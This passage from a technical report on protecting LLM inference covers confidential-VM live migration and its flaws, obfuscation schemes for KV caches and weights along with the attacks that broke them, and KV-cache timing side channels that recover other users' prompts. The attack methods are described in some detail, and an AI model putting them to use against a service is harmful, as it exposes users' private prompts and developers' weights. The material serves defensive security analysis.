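Live migration moves a VM with only a brief pause. In the usual method, pre-copy, the host copies the VM's memory while the VM runs, recopies pages that have changed, and pauses the VM to send the last changes. Post-copy starts the VM at the destination, then fetches the remaining memory. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues write that almost no real system uses post-copy, because a failure partway through can lose data.

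When a host moves an ordinary VM, it can read the memory it copies. Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2026) describes how a host can move a confidential VM without being able to read its contents. The spec is a draft, but its main steps match those in the edition Intel (2025) published the previous September.

Two components do the trusted work. The TDX module is Intel's software for managing confidential VMs, and it runs in a protected mode of the CPU. A migration TD is a separate confidential VM on each machine that decides whether a move is allowed (TD stands for trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential VM). The move then proceeds as follows:

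1. The host creates the VM as migratable and binds a migration TD to it before the VM's launch measurement is final. Both facts appear in the VM's attestation report.
2. The migration TDs on the two machines attest to each other, set up an encrypted connection, and check the migration policy, which can require minimum firmware versions.
3. The TDX module on each machine generates a new AES-256-GCM key. The migration TDs exchange these keys and tell both modules which version of the migration protocol to use.
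4. The source module encrypts the memory pages, and the host carries them across. The destination module checks and decrypts them, and stores them under a new hardware memory key. The source module tracks pages that change during the copy, so that the latest version must arrive.
5. The source VM pauses, and its module exports the last changes and the state of the CPU.
6. The source module issues a start token, a signed-off promise that the VM won't run there. The destination can't start the VM without it.
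7. Once the VM is running at the destination, the host removes the source VM.

If the move fails before the source issues the start token, the source can resume the VM. After that, it needs an abort token from the destination to resume, which confirms that the VM won't run there. The host therefore can't run both copies, although it can always refuse to run either.

AMD's SEV-SNP has a similar design. A migration agent, itself a confidential VM, controls where another VM may move and passes that VM's keys and state to the agent on the destination machine. The firmware encrypts the memory pages for transfer. The VM's policy must permit a migration agent, and the VM's attestation report identifies the agent. An operator has to confirm that the hypervisor supports this feature, since the firmware provides only part of what it needs.

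Migration adds a lot of code that the owner of the weights has to trust. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.5 of the TDX module, which added live migration and nested VMs, has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0. The Google researchers worked with Intel and found five vulnerabilities.

The most serious flaw let the host take over a migratable VM completely. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the host could change the VM's settings during import, after the module had checked them, and turn the VM into a debug VM with readable memory. The host can start a migration at any time, so it could wait until the VM had passed attestation and received the weights.

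Intel (2026) rated its advisory for the module "high" and released firmware updates. Module versions from 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 onwards, depending on the platform, fix all five vulnerabilities. Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. An earlier review of version 1.5 by Intel and Microsoft confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them let an attacker break the basic protection of confidential VMs by forging attestation data or taking over the whole module.

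The migration TD enforces the policy, but Google's team did not review it because it wasn't considered ready. Intel's public version, *MigTD*, is sample code meant to show the concept. A developer who doesn't need live migration should therefore have the key broker refuse any VM marked as migratable.

### VMs with a confidential GPU

Intel's protocol moves a VM's private memory, CPU state and control data, but not the memory of attached devices, so it does not move the weights and KV caches in a GPU's memory. A device with direct access to private memory must be detached before the VM pauses.

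Copying them separately would be difficult. Pre-copy requires tracking which pages have changed, and Huang and colleagues point out that GPUs lack the hardware to record this. POS avoids this problem by intercepting GPU commands, but the host can't intercept a confidential VM's commands. The destination also has a different physical GPU, so the VM would have to attest that GPU and agree on new session keys with it before using it.

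Intel's protocol therefore can't live-migrate a confidential VM together with its GPU's contents, and POS doesn't provide the missing support. Operators should assume that such a migration isn't possible unless the GPU and cloud vendors document support for the exact configuration. A platform described as supporting "confidential VM migration" may support it only for the CPU side.

The practical alternative is to replace the VM. The operator starts a new one at the destination, attests its CPU and GPU, loads the weights from the encrypted store, and sends new requests there. The old VM finishes its current answers or hands their tokens to the new VM, then shuts down. This needs two sets of GPUs for a while, but nobody has to create or transfer an image that contains the weights.

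### A safe order for the move

Whatever the operator moves, the source should keep its state until the destination has confirmed that it has everything, and should stop before the destination begins. One procedure that does this is:

1. The operator registers the move with the key broker, naming the source, the destination and the state to be moved. The broker gives the move a number that it never reuses.
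2. The broker attests the destination's CPU and GPU, checks their firmware versions, and releases the keys.
3. The source sends the state under a new key, with the move's number in the authenticated label.
4. The destination verifies the data and confirms that it is complete, but doesn't answer users yet.
5. The source stops and confirms this to the broker, which then allows the destination to start.
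6. The source erases its copy, and the broker withdraws its permission to fetch keys.

Erasing data from the source takes different steps depending on whether the whole VM shuts down or only one session moves. If the VM shuts down, the GPU can delete its session keys and wipe its memory, and the VM's memory is unreadable without its hardware key. If only one session moves, the server keeps running, and serving software commonly just marks the session's cache blocks as free. The old data stays there until another request overwrites it, so the software must deliberately overwrite those blocks and also delete any copies in host memory and on disk.

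The host may also have kept the encrypted pages from a VM migration. Intel suggests that the host hold each page until the destination confirms its arrival, and nothing can force the host to delete it afterwards. The copies stay secret only as long as the migration keys do. Migration TDs typically use Diffie-Hellman to agree on the key for their connection, so recorded pages are vulnerable to the same "harvest now, decrypt later" attack as recorded TLS traffic. This is another reason not to migrate a VM while it holds weights that must stay secret for many years.

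### Old images, duplicate copies and failed moves

An attacker who controls storage may restore an old image in place of the current one. This could bring back deleted conversations or an expired permission to run the model. It can also make the restored program reuse nonces. The old image still has a valid tag, so the key broker should record the latest version number outside the image and refuse to release the key for any earlier version. It should also issue new session keys after every restore. An engineer can test this by saving two images and trying to restore the older one.

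TDX live migration uses new keys for every move and enforces page order, so old pages fail verification. It doesn't support saved snapshots, so an operator who stores them has to build this protection separately.

Two live copies are dangerous even if both are up to date. They may use the same nonces, and the second copy may run outside the developer's licence and logging. Start and abort tokens prevent this in TDX. For other moves, the broker can let only one instance hold a valid permission at a time. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule, with one system identifier for each running instance. Its system was built for SGX and Keystone, which protect single applications, not VMs with GPUs. A tester should start the destination and then try to resume the source, once with the network working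 and once with the source cut off from the broker.

Moving a VM to a machine with outdated firmware can also weaken its protection. The VM's earlier attestation doesn't show this, because it describes the source machine. Intel gives each trusted component a security version number, and the migration policy should set a minimum for each one. The user's software and the key broker should also request new attestation evidence after the move. An operator can test the policy by offering a destination whose TDX module is older than the patched versions. The migration TD should reject that destination. On AMD's Milan processors, version checks aren't reliable, because an attacker with the chip's root seed can forge the version.

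A failed move can leave a partial cache, decrypted weights or a temporary image on either machine. If the source fails during a ServerlessLLM migration, the scheduler instructs the destination to clear the rebuilt cache and unload the model. This works only if the destination receives and follows the instruction. A server that has lost its network connection may also look as if it has failed while it still holds every user's cache. Each machine should therefore erase unfinished transfers itself after a time limit. To check this, a tester can use the same kind of dummy model used to test stored weights, add a conversation containing a known pattern, interrupt the move at each step, and then search both machines.

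## Protection when the accelerator itself is not trusted

Many devices that run language models, including phones, laptops and cheaper data-centre servers, have no confidential GPU. A developer may also distrust confidential mode because attackers have extracted attestation keys. The remaining option is to disguise data before it reaches the GPU while still letting the GPU compute with it.

Most of these schemes obfuscate the data by multiplying it by secret matrices instead of encrypting it with a standard cipher such as AES. Cryptographers have studied AES for decades, whereas each obfuscation scheme relies on its own, much newer security argument. Researchers have already broken several of these schemes.

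### Changing the vectors without changing the scores

Attention uses keys only through their dot products with queries. A server can therefore multiply every key by a secret invertible matrix M if it also multiplies every query by the transposed inverse of M:

k′ = kM,  q′ = q(M⁻¹)ᵀ,  so that q′·k′ = q·k

For a two-dimensional example, let M have the rows (2, 3) and (1, 2):

| | Original | Disguised |
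|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 5) | (−11, 8) |
| First key | (3, 1) | (7, 11) |
| Second key | (4, 1) | (9, 14) |
| Score with the first key | 2×3 + 5×1 = 11 | −11×7 + 8×11 = 11 |
| Score with the second key | 2×4 + 5×1 = 13 | −11×9 + 8×14 = 13 |

The numbers in the cache change without affecting the attention scores or the model's answer. A second secret matrix disguises the values, and the weight matrix that follows attention undoes it. The developer can build these multiplications into the model's weights beforehand (called fusing), so that the GPU produces disguised keys and values directly.

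Models such as Llama rotate keys according to their position, which limits the choice of M. Fusing works only if multiplying by M before this rotation gives the same result as multiplying after it, and the M in the example does not meet this condition. Luo and colleagues therefore build M from 2×2 blocks that each rotate, and optionally scale, one pair of numbers. A key of 128 numbers has 64 pairs, so with rotation alone the secret consists of 64 angles instead of 16,384 free entries.

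### KV-Shield's fixed permutation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed KV-Shield for phones in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*. KV-Shield's secret matrix is a permutation, which only reorders the numbers in a vector. When the model starts, a TEE applies the same permutation to the columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V. The GPU then computes attention with the reordered vectors, and the TEE restores the original order of the result.

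Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the GPU's small working memory, as in LeftoverLocals, but not its main memory. KV-Shield fails against an attacker who can read both if the model is public. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) point out in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that this attacker knows the original weights W, can read the permuted weights WR on the GPU, and can recover the permutation R by comparing the columns of W and WR.

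Even without the permuted weights, the attacker can recognize a reordered key by sorting its numbers, since reordering doesn't change them. For example, (7, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 7) both sort to (1, 3, 7). Luo and colleagues add that KV-Shield doesn't work with the position-dependent rotation in Llama and Qwen, and that it never changes its permutation, so an attacker can learn the permutation from known prompts.

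KV-Shield was also too slow to use. In an emulated TEE with 16 MB of memory, restoring the order of one vector of Llama 2 7B's width took 4.3 seconds per layer, which would add more than two minutes to every token. Yang and colleagues used simple loops, so faster code could reduce this delay, but it would not fix the security problem.

### Why chosen prompts expose a plain transform

A stronger disguise mixes the numbers instead of reordering them. If K is a block of cached keys with one row per token, the server can store

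K′ = SKM

M mixes the numbers within each key, and S mixes the tokens in the block. For a block of 16 tokens with keys of 128 numbers, S is a 16×16 matrix and M is 128×128. Sorting no longer helps the attacker because the original numbers no longer appear in the block.

Luo and colleagues considered this design and rejected it. An attacker who can submit prompts and read the resulting caches knows both K and K′ for each prompt. Subtracting two blocks gives

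K₁′ − K₂′ = S(K₁ − K₂)M

Suppose K₁ and K₂ differ only in the entry at row i and column j. The right-hand side is then that difference times column i of S times row j of M, so the attacker can read off the column and the row up to a scale factor. Real prompts don't produce single-entry differences, but an attacker can choose prompts to approximate them. The work grows as b²d + bd² for b tokens and d numbers per key. For this block, that is about 295,000, which is trivial for any computer.

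### KV-Cloak

To stop this attack, Luo and colleagues' KV-Cloak adds a shuffle that changes with every block:

K′ = SP(K + A)M

P puts the tokens of the block in a random order. This doesn't affect the answer as long as the values move with their keys, because each key already contains its position and attention can add up the tokens' contributions in any order. Sixteen tokens have about 21 trillion possible orders, and Luo and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to search through them to find the secrets.

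A is a marker whose values are three to four times larger than any the keys normally contain. After undoing S and M, the server can find where the marker has moved and subtract it, so it never has to store P. The marker is also meant to improve security by keeping rows distinct, because shuffling hides nothing when a block contains the same token 16 times and its rows are identical.

With M fused into the weights, KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache on Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.45% of prefill time. Its secret matrices take up 898 KB. Luo and colleagues' own reconstruction attacks recovered nothing better than random text from the disguised caches. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU didn't change on any of six models, and scores on the reading test SQuAD changed by at most 0.006.

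They reject AES because it took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte in the same test. That is only about 0.33 GB/s, far below the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured on one CPU core, so the result reflects a slow implementation more than a limit of encryption. AES on the CPU also requires moving the data off the GPU, but a cache bound for disk or another machine must leave the GPU anyway.

The claim that KV-Cloak is lossless also needs qualification. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared its next-token scores with those of an unprotected model. In 32-bit arithmetic, KV-Cloak failed every check where a block mixed real tokens with padding and passed 99% of the others. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, it passed about 1%. The test is strict, and a small difference in scores need not change the answer, but an operator should still test KV-Cloak with the number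 format and padding that the service uses.

### Repeated tokens reveal KV-Cloak's secrets

Yi and colleagues also found an attack that avoids searching the 21 trillion possible row orders, and KV-Cloak's developers confirmed it in November 2026. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token many times. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on its token, so all 16 rows of a block are identical, and shuffling them changes only the position of the marker, which occupies a single row. The block can therefore take only 16 forms, C₁ to C₁₆, one for each position of the marker.

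Subtracting two of these forms cancels the repeated token:

C_i − C_j = (s_i − s_j)aᵀ

Here s_i is the i-th column of S, and a is the marker row. The attacker works out S and the marker from such differences, then uses the repeated token's known value vector to find the angles in M. One known vector is enough because M only rotates pairs of numbers; a general matrix would require more.

The attacker can now remove the disguise from another user's block and look up each row in a table of value vectors computed from the public model. Yi and colleagues did this for 3,000 real prompts on eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and recovered every token in every complete block. On the model where they varied the probe's length, 2,048 tokens were enough in all 100 trials. Working out the secrets took less than two seconds on each of the two models they timed.

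The attack reveals which 16 tokens a block contains, but not their order. When a language model guessed the order, it put only 29% of tokens in the right place and rebuilt one of 602 prompts exactly. But an attacker may not need the order. Given the surrounding text and 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar value, Yi and colleagues' program picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

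The attack requires the attacker's prompt and the victim's to use the same secrets. KV-Cloak's published software creates S, M and the marker once and reuses them, but Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services share them between customers. When they replaced all three, the old calibration recovered only 0.4% of tokens. Replacing just S and the marker reduced recovery to 1.7%.

An operator who uses KV-Cloak should therefore give each customer separate secrets and change them often. Doing this for M is awkward because M is built into weights that all customers share. New secrets stop this attack, but nobody has shown that they make the scheme secure. Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption instead.

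### GELO's fresh mixing

GELO, Belikov and Fedotov's own scheme, protects hidden states while a GPU computes with them. They designed it for data centres with a few confidential GPUs and many ordinary ones. The confidential GPU puts the hidden states of a batch of tokens into the rows of a matrix H, chooses a random invertible matrix A, and sends AH to an ordinary GPU. That GPU multiplies it by the weights W, and the confidential GPU undoes the mixing:

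A⁻¹(AHW) = HW

In GELO, each row that the ordinary GPU receives is a mixture of all the tokens in the batch. The mixing matrix A is new for every batch, so an attacker who works out one mixture learns nothing about the next. Attention and the KV cache stay on the confidential GPU. The ordinary GPU holds the weights unmasked, so GELO protects prompts sent to open models but not a developer's secret weights.

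Many different pairs of A and H give the same product, so algebra alone can't recover H. But hidden states have statistical patterns that an attacker can exploit. If A is orthogonal, which makes it easy to invert, the product also satisfies

(AH)ᵀ(AH) = HᵀH

and the ordinary GPU can see how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. Belikov and Fedotov therefore add random "shield" rows, about 5% of the batch. With shield rows of normal length, the best 5% of an attack's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or more to the true vectors on batches of at least 256 rows (1 would be a perfect match). With shield rows ten times longer, that threshold fell below 0.28.

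They also trained a neural network to undo the mixing and report that it failed under strong mixing and shielding. The network did better when a batch contained only a few texts. With 64 tokens from each of four texts, and shield rows five times the normal length, it assigned 41% probability to the correct vectors, compared with 6.5% by chance. With many short texts, it did little better than chance. A user's privacy therefore depends on how much other traffic the server has. Belikov and Fedotov say that they offer no cryptographic proof.

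In a microbenchmark, GELO took 20 to 33% longer than sending undisguised data to another GPU for batches of up to 4,096 tokens, and 50% longer at 8,192 tokens. In a working prototype running CodeLlama-7B, prefill throughput fell 82%, from 3,679 tokens a second on one machine's GPU to 669 with three remote workers. Matrix multiplication took less than 2% of the time spent on remote calls, and preparing and moving data took most of the rest. Better engineering could reduce this loss, but the microbenchmark is not a reliable estimate of the slowdown in a complete service.

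### Models on customers' own devices

When a developer installs a model on a customer's phone or computer, the customer may see the prompts but should not be able to copy the weights.

The device's TEE could run the whole model, but only slowly. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of a modern server CPU as about 1.2 trillion operations a second and that of an Nvidia H20 GPU as more than 145 trillion. At the CPU's rate, Llama-3.1-8B would need about 13 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt. TEEs on small devices also lack memory. Yang and colleagues list four boards and mobile chips whose TEEs have only 15 to 32 MB.

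Developers therefore split each layer between the TEE, which does the small steps such as normalisation, and the GPU, which does the large matrix multiplications. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes which weights need masking: the query, key and value matrices, the matrix that follows attention, and the large matrices in the rest of the layer. For an input X, weights W and a mask R, the GPU computes X(W + R), and the TEE subtracts XR to get XW.

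A completely random R would hide the weights well, but computing XR would take as much work as computing XW. Designers therefore choose masks that take little computation to remove. A sparse mask changes only a few entries, and a low-rank mask is the product of two thin matrices. Other schemes reorder or rescale the columns of W. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, removing a mask of rank 8 takes about 0.4% of the multiplications in XW.

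### What attackers recovered from masked weights

The structure that reduces a mask's computational overhead also makes the mask easier to remove. ShadowNet, which splits image-recognition networks between trusted hardware and an untrusted accelerator, is an early example. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes how an attacker can separate ShadowNet's random masks from the weights because the mask values vary much more than the weights do. The attacker then uses a public model to put the recovered weights back in order.

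Later attacks also rely on a public model. Many developers fine-tune an open model on private data, which often leaves each column of weights pointing in nearly the same direction as before. Masking the columns by reordering them or multiplying them by positive numbers doesn't change their directions. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that the ArrowMatch attack uses this similarity to match masked columns with those of the public model. A newer scheme, ArrowCloak, adds a mask that turns each column away from its original direction.

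However, Zhou and colleagues point out that a low-rank mask affects only a few dimensions. If every mask is a multiple of one secret vector, an attacker who finds that vector can ignore its direction and compare the columns in the remaining 4,095 dimensions.

The Collapse attack combines several masked versions of the same weights, which the TEE itself supplies when it changes the masks, a step meant to improve security. After removing most of the masking, the attacker corrects the remaining errors by training on the model's answers, typically with less than 1% as much data as the original training set.

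The resulting substitute performs about as well as the stolen model, though its weights are not identical. Collapse succeeded against ArrowCloak and two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO, in experiments with language and image models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

Zhou and colleagues also propose stronger masks, which on average reduced the substitute's accuracy to that of a model built from queries alone. But they tested the masks only against the original Collapse attack, not an adapted version, and do not claim that the masks are secure in general. If a developer trained a model from scratch, the attacker would have no related public model to compare it with. Even so, masking alone is a poor choice for protecting valuable weights.

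### Why attention is hard to split

Attention creates far more data than the other steps because it compares every token with the earlier ones. A 6,000-token prompt and 32 heads produce about 1.15 billion scores per layer, or 2.3 GB at 16 bits each. If the TEE computes softmax, the scores must travel to it and the resulting fractions back. Over 32 layers, that is almost 150 GB of traffic, or half as much if the software skips comparisons with future tokens.

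Chen and colleagues' system, VeriAttn, avoids these transfers by running all of prefill attention on the GPU. The TEE only checks the results. To check a matrix product C = AB, for example, it can choose a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

The check requires three matrix-vector multiplications, which is much less work than recomputing AB, and a wrong C is unlikely to pass. VeriAttn adapts this check to rounded numbers and adds a separate check for the exponentials in softmax.

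On an Intel TDX server, VeriAttn reduced the time to first token for 6,000-token prompts by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4 compared with the usual split. Decode needs a different method when the KV cache doesn't fit in the GPU. The CPU then computes attention for part of the cache in its own memory, so that part doesn't have to be sent to the GPU. This is practical because decode depends mainly on memory speed, where the GPU is about 8 times as fast as the CPU, compared with 120 times for arithmetic.

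VeriAttn detects when a GPU returns false results, but it doesn't hide the weights or prompts from the GPU. GELO and the schemes tested by Zhou and colleagues rely on the GPU to return correct results. A user who needs both secrecy and correct answers would have to combine the two kinds of protection, and Chen and colleagues leave secrecy as a separate problem.

### Computing on encrypted or divided data

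Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The server applies its unencrypted weights to the encrypted prompt, producing an encrypted KV cache and an encrypted answer. The user decrypts the answer without seeing the weights. Someone who copies the server's memory can read the weights but not the conversations.

Homomorphic encryption is slow. Yang and colleagues timed one attention layer with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, processing a single token on a laptop CPU. Ordinary software took 0.18 milliseconds, while the homomorphic-encryption libraries TenSEAL and Concrete ML took 25.6 seconds and 867 seconds. At those speeds, 32 such layers would take about 14 minutes with TenSEAL and almost 8 hours with Concrete ML, excluding the rest of the model. These 2024 tests used general-purpose libraries, so they are a poor measure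 of newer specialised systems. Yi and colleagues mention one from 2026, Cachemir, which optimises homomorphic encryption for models with a KV cache.

Secure multi-party computation divides secrets between organisations instead. To hide the number 11, for example, the user could send 47 to one company and −36 to another. Each share looks random on its own, but together they add up to 11. The companies can add secret numbers without communicating, but must exchange messages to multiply two secrets or compute softmax. If the weights are divided in the same way, neither company sees the model or the prompt unless the two collude, in which case they can recover both. Belikov and Fedotov consider the requirement that companies not collude hard to meet in many real deployments.

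Network exchanges can account for most of the delay. For example, if each of 32 layers needed ten sequential exchanges of 20 milliseconds each, waiting for the network would add 6.4 seconds per token, and a faster GPU would not shorten that wait.

PermLLM, from 2024, reduces the work by dividing the data only for linear steps. For steps such as softmax, the user's computer works on readable numbers in a shuffled order. According to its title, PermLLM performs private inference within 3 seconds over a wide-area network. However, Yi and colleagues found that repeated tokens also leave it with only a few distinguishable row orders, though they did not go on to recover any secrets. CryptoGen, from 2026, combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption.

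Belikov and Fedotov estimate that current cryptographic methods typically add more than 100 times the latency, but they don't tie this figure to a particular model, network or context length. Before choosing such a system, a buyer should ask how many seconds each token takes and how many bytes of traffic it generates, measured with the intended model and a realistic prompt.

### Comparing the methods

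The costs below come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

| Method | Secret protected | Who or what must be trusted | Strength of guarantee | Measured or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Shield | Prompts in the cache | The device's TEE | Fails if an attacker can compare public and permuted weights | 4.3 seconds per layer and token in an emulated TEE |
| KV-Cloak | Prompts in stored caches | The serving software and the GPU it uses | Broken when attacker and victim share secrets | 0.45% of prefill time |
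| GELO | Prompts | A confidential GPU, and the ordinary GPU to compute correctly | No proof, and weaker with few texts in a batch | 20–50% more time in a microbenchmark, 82% lower throughput in a prototype |
| Masked weights on a device | Fine-tuned weights | The device's TEE | Collapse built working substitutes from three schemes | Varies by scheme, with little TEE work by design |
| VeriAttn | None, but detects false results | The CPU's TEE | A random check that a wrong result is unlikely to pass | 2.6–3.4 times faster to the first token than the usual split |
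| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts and caches | The user's device, which holds the key | Cryptographic secrecy from the server | 25.6 seconds or more per attention layer for one token in 2024 |
| Multi-party computation | Prompts, and weights if also divided | The organisations, not to collude | Cryptographic secrecy unless they collude | Over 100 times the latency, by a general estimate |

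## What response times and encrypted traffic reveal about prompts

Encryption and trusted hardware can hide what a server computes, but not how long the work takes. A customer with only ordinary API access can use response times to find out what other customers have asked. Someone watching the network can learn about an answer from the size and timing of its encrypted packets.

### Testing a guess against a shared cache

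Suppose a clinic's software sends the prompt "Summarise the record of patient 4821", followed by a page of fixed instructions, and the server keeps the KV cache. If another customer sends the same text, the server reuses the cache, skips most of prefill, and returns the first token sooner. If that customer writes 4822 instead, the server can reuse only the part before the number. The customer can therefore try one number after another and watch for a fast reply.

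In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured how much a cached prefix shortens the time to first token (TTFT) on an NVIDIA A100 running Qwen2.5-7B. With a 2,119-token prefix, TTFT was 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to compute the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was cached. The difference is about 0.055 milliseconds per token, so caching a single 16-token block shortens TTFT by only about 1 millisecond. An attacker gets a much clearer signal if the unknown part of the prompt comes early and a long known text follows it, because one wrong token prevents the server from reusing its block or any later one.

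Encrypting the cache doesn't stop timing attacks, because the server decrypts the blocks before using them and a hit is still faster than a miss. Unlike someone who reconstructs a prompt from a stolen cache, the attacker never sees the cache and doesn't need the weights. Giving each customer a separate encryption key stops the attack, but only because customers can no longer share cached prefixes.

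### Three ways to recover a prompt

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes EarlyBird, an attack that rebuilds a prompt one token at a time. It relies on serving software such as SGLang, which can match prefixes token by token. The attacker tries likely next tokens, keeps the one that produces a cache hit, and repeats the process. In local tests, a classifier distinguished hits from misses with 99% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The attack recovered system prompts with 89.0% accuracy, using about 111 requests per recovered token.

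The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, so a wrong guess looks like a hit if the attacker repeats it. Song and colleagues solve this by sending batches of unrelated requests until the server discards the old entries. This may also remove the victim's entry, so the method works better on text the victim sends constantly, such as an application's system prompt, than on a question someone asks once.

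The PromptPeek attack, published in 2025, uses the order of replies to test guesses about a prompt. Song and colleagues explain that SGLang can give priority to the waiting requests with the longest cached match. An attacker can therefore submit many guesses at once and see which one the server handles first, without measuring millisecond differences. The attack becomes less effective on a busy server. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports that PromptPeek recovered shorter pieces of text above roughly 200 simultaneous users, because the server ran short of memory and discarded caches sooner.

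In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked applications that insert a user's words into a fixed template. Knowing the template, they generated likely entries for the missing field. In a medical question-answering system, they recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases and the exact description of symptoms in 13.5%.

They also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them to anyone who asks a similar question. A cache hit returns an answer without running the model, and the attacker only needs to come close to the victim's wording. Success rates on a legal-advice service ranged from 43% to 100%.

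These results depend heavily on the model. In an independent comparison, Yan and Zhang (*Mirage*, 2026) ran EarlyBird against three models on SGLang, with 467 candidates for the first token of a private name or term. It succeeded 92.4% of the time on a 14-billion-weight model, 33.4% on Llama-3-8B, and 6.2% on a 1.8-billion-weight model. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so the attacker has a bigger timing difference to measure.

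### Which services shared their caches

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache between customers from different organisations for at least one model. But they could not develop a practical way to extract prompts, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token over the internet.

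The audit also found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small reused prefixes even when the endings differed, which is possible only if the computation for each token does not depend on later tokens. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model is a decoder-only transformer, a detail OpenAI had not published.

After the team contacted them, at least five providers made changes such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared. For the chat models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within an organisation, as they had documented. DeepSeek said it kept each user's cache separate, and the cache-hit counts in its replies confirmed this. Cache reuse exposes a prompt to a stranger only if the stranger shares the cache, so reuse alone does not justify Song and colleagues' earlier listing of Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI as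 vulnerable.

These findings describe services in 2024 and early 2025, and providers may have changed their policies since. A company with sensitive prompts should check how its provider separates caches now and repeat the audit. Sharing a cache across an organisation may still be too broad for a company whose departments keep secrets from each other. Operators who run their own servers have to separate caches themselves. vLLM has accepted a customer-specific value called `cache_salt` since version 0.9, but without one its cache keys depend only on the text.

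### How many guesses does an attacker need?

Luo and colleagues consider these timing attacks computationally infeasible. vLLM reuses only complete blocks, which are 16 tokens long by default, so an attacker has to guess all 16 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. Addagada, however, cites success rates of up to 100%.

The two claims rest on different assumptions about what the attacker already knows. In the clinic example, the attacker knows the whole template and lacks only a four-digit number, so the block has 10,000 possible values, regardless of how many tokens it contains.

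| What the attacker has to find out | Possible blocks | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one particular patient number is in the cache | 1 | 1 |
| An unknown four-digit number in a known template | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| An unknown eight-digit number in a known template | 100 million | 100 million |
| Sixteen completely unknown tokens | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |

On average, the attacker finds the four-digit number after about 5,000 guesses. Doubling the block size to 32 tokens makes the search harder only if the additional space contains text that the attacker doesn't know, rather than more of the template. A smaller block can make the search easier. If the software matches single tokens and each digit is a token, the attacker can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 guesses.

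Yan and Zhang give a general lower limit on the number of probes k for an attacker who wants to be almost certain of the answer:

k ≥ H / C

H is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits, given what the attacker already knows, and C is the most information one probe can provide. If the secret is one of ten thousand equally likely numbers, H is 13.3 bits. If a probe reveals only hit or miss, C is at most one bit, so no strategy can succeed reliably with fewer than 14 probes. The attacker in the example needs far more because each probe tests only one number and usually misses, which reveals little.

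Luo and colleagues' argument therefore holds for free text on a server with 16-token blocks, although 10⁸⁰ exaggerates the difficulty. If a language model reduced the uncertainty to four bits per token, for example, there would still be about 10¹⁹ possible blocks. The argument fails for templates and doesn't apply to software that matches single tokens.

The 100% figure needs qualification too. Addagada's own 100% results come from a simulation in which a correct guess always produces a recognisable hit, and he describes them as controls, not findings. The published attacks also solve different problems. Choosing the right prompt from a list, as Addagada's version of PromptPeek does, is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one.

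Trying ten thousand guesses is feasible but not trivial. With a false-positive rate of 0.3%, about 30 wrong numbers would look like hits, and the attacker would have to clear the cache and test them again. Zheng and colleagues list cache lifetimes of 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI and 5 minutes for Anthropic in 2024, so trying every number within 5 minutes would require 33 requests a second. Checking whether one known patient's record is in the cache takes only one request, and neither rate limits nor larger blocks prevent it.

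### Busy servers leak less, but not reliably

When many requests compete for a GPU, waiting times can hide the difference in response time between a cache hit and a miss. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable at high request rates. The difference was also smaller on an H100 than on an A100, because the H100 processes uncached prompts faster.

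Abu Bakar measured how extra load affects the timing difference between cache hits and misses on a vLLM server with real users. The difference between average hit and miss times fell from 0.78 to 0.21 standard deviations when two programs sent additional requests, and adding more load had no clear effect. In pairs of cached and uncached requests, the cached one was faster 79% of the time before the extra load and 63% with it, where 50% would be chance.

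An attacker can recover some of the accuracy lost to load by repeating the measurement. If each of nine independent pairs gives the right answer with probability 0.63, a majority vote is right about 80% of the time. At 0.79, it is right 98% of the time. The attacker's own cache entries make it difficult to keep the pairs independent, but the attacker can also wait for a quiet hour, so operators should not count load as a defence.

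### Separating customers

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. Salting achieves the same separation within one cache. Because each block's hash in vLLM includes the previous one, adding a customer-specific salt σ to the first hash changes all of them:

h₀ = H(σ, first block),  h_j = H(h_(j−1), block j)

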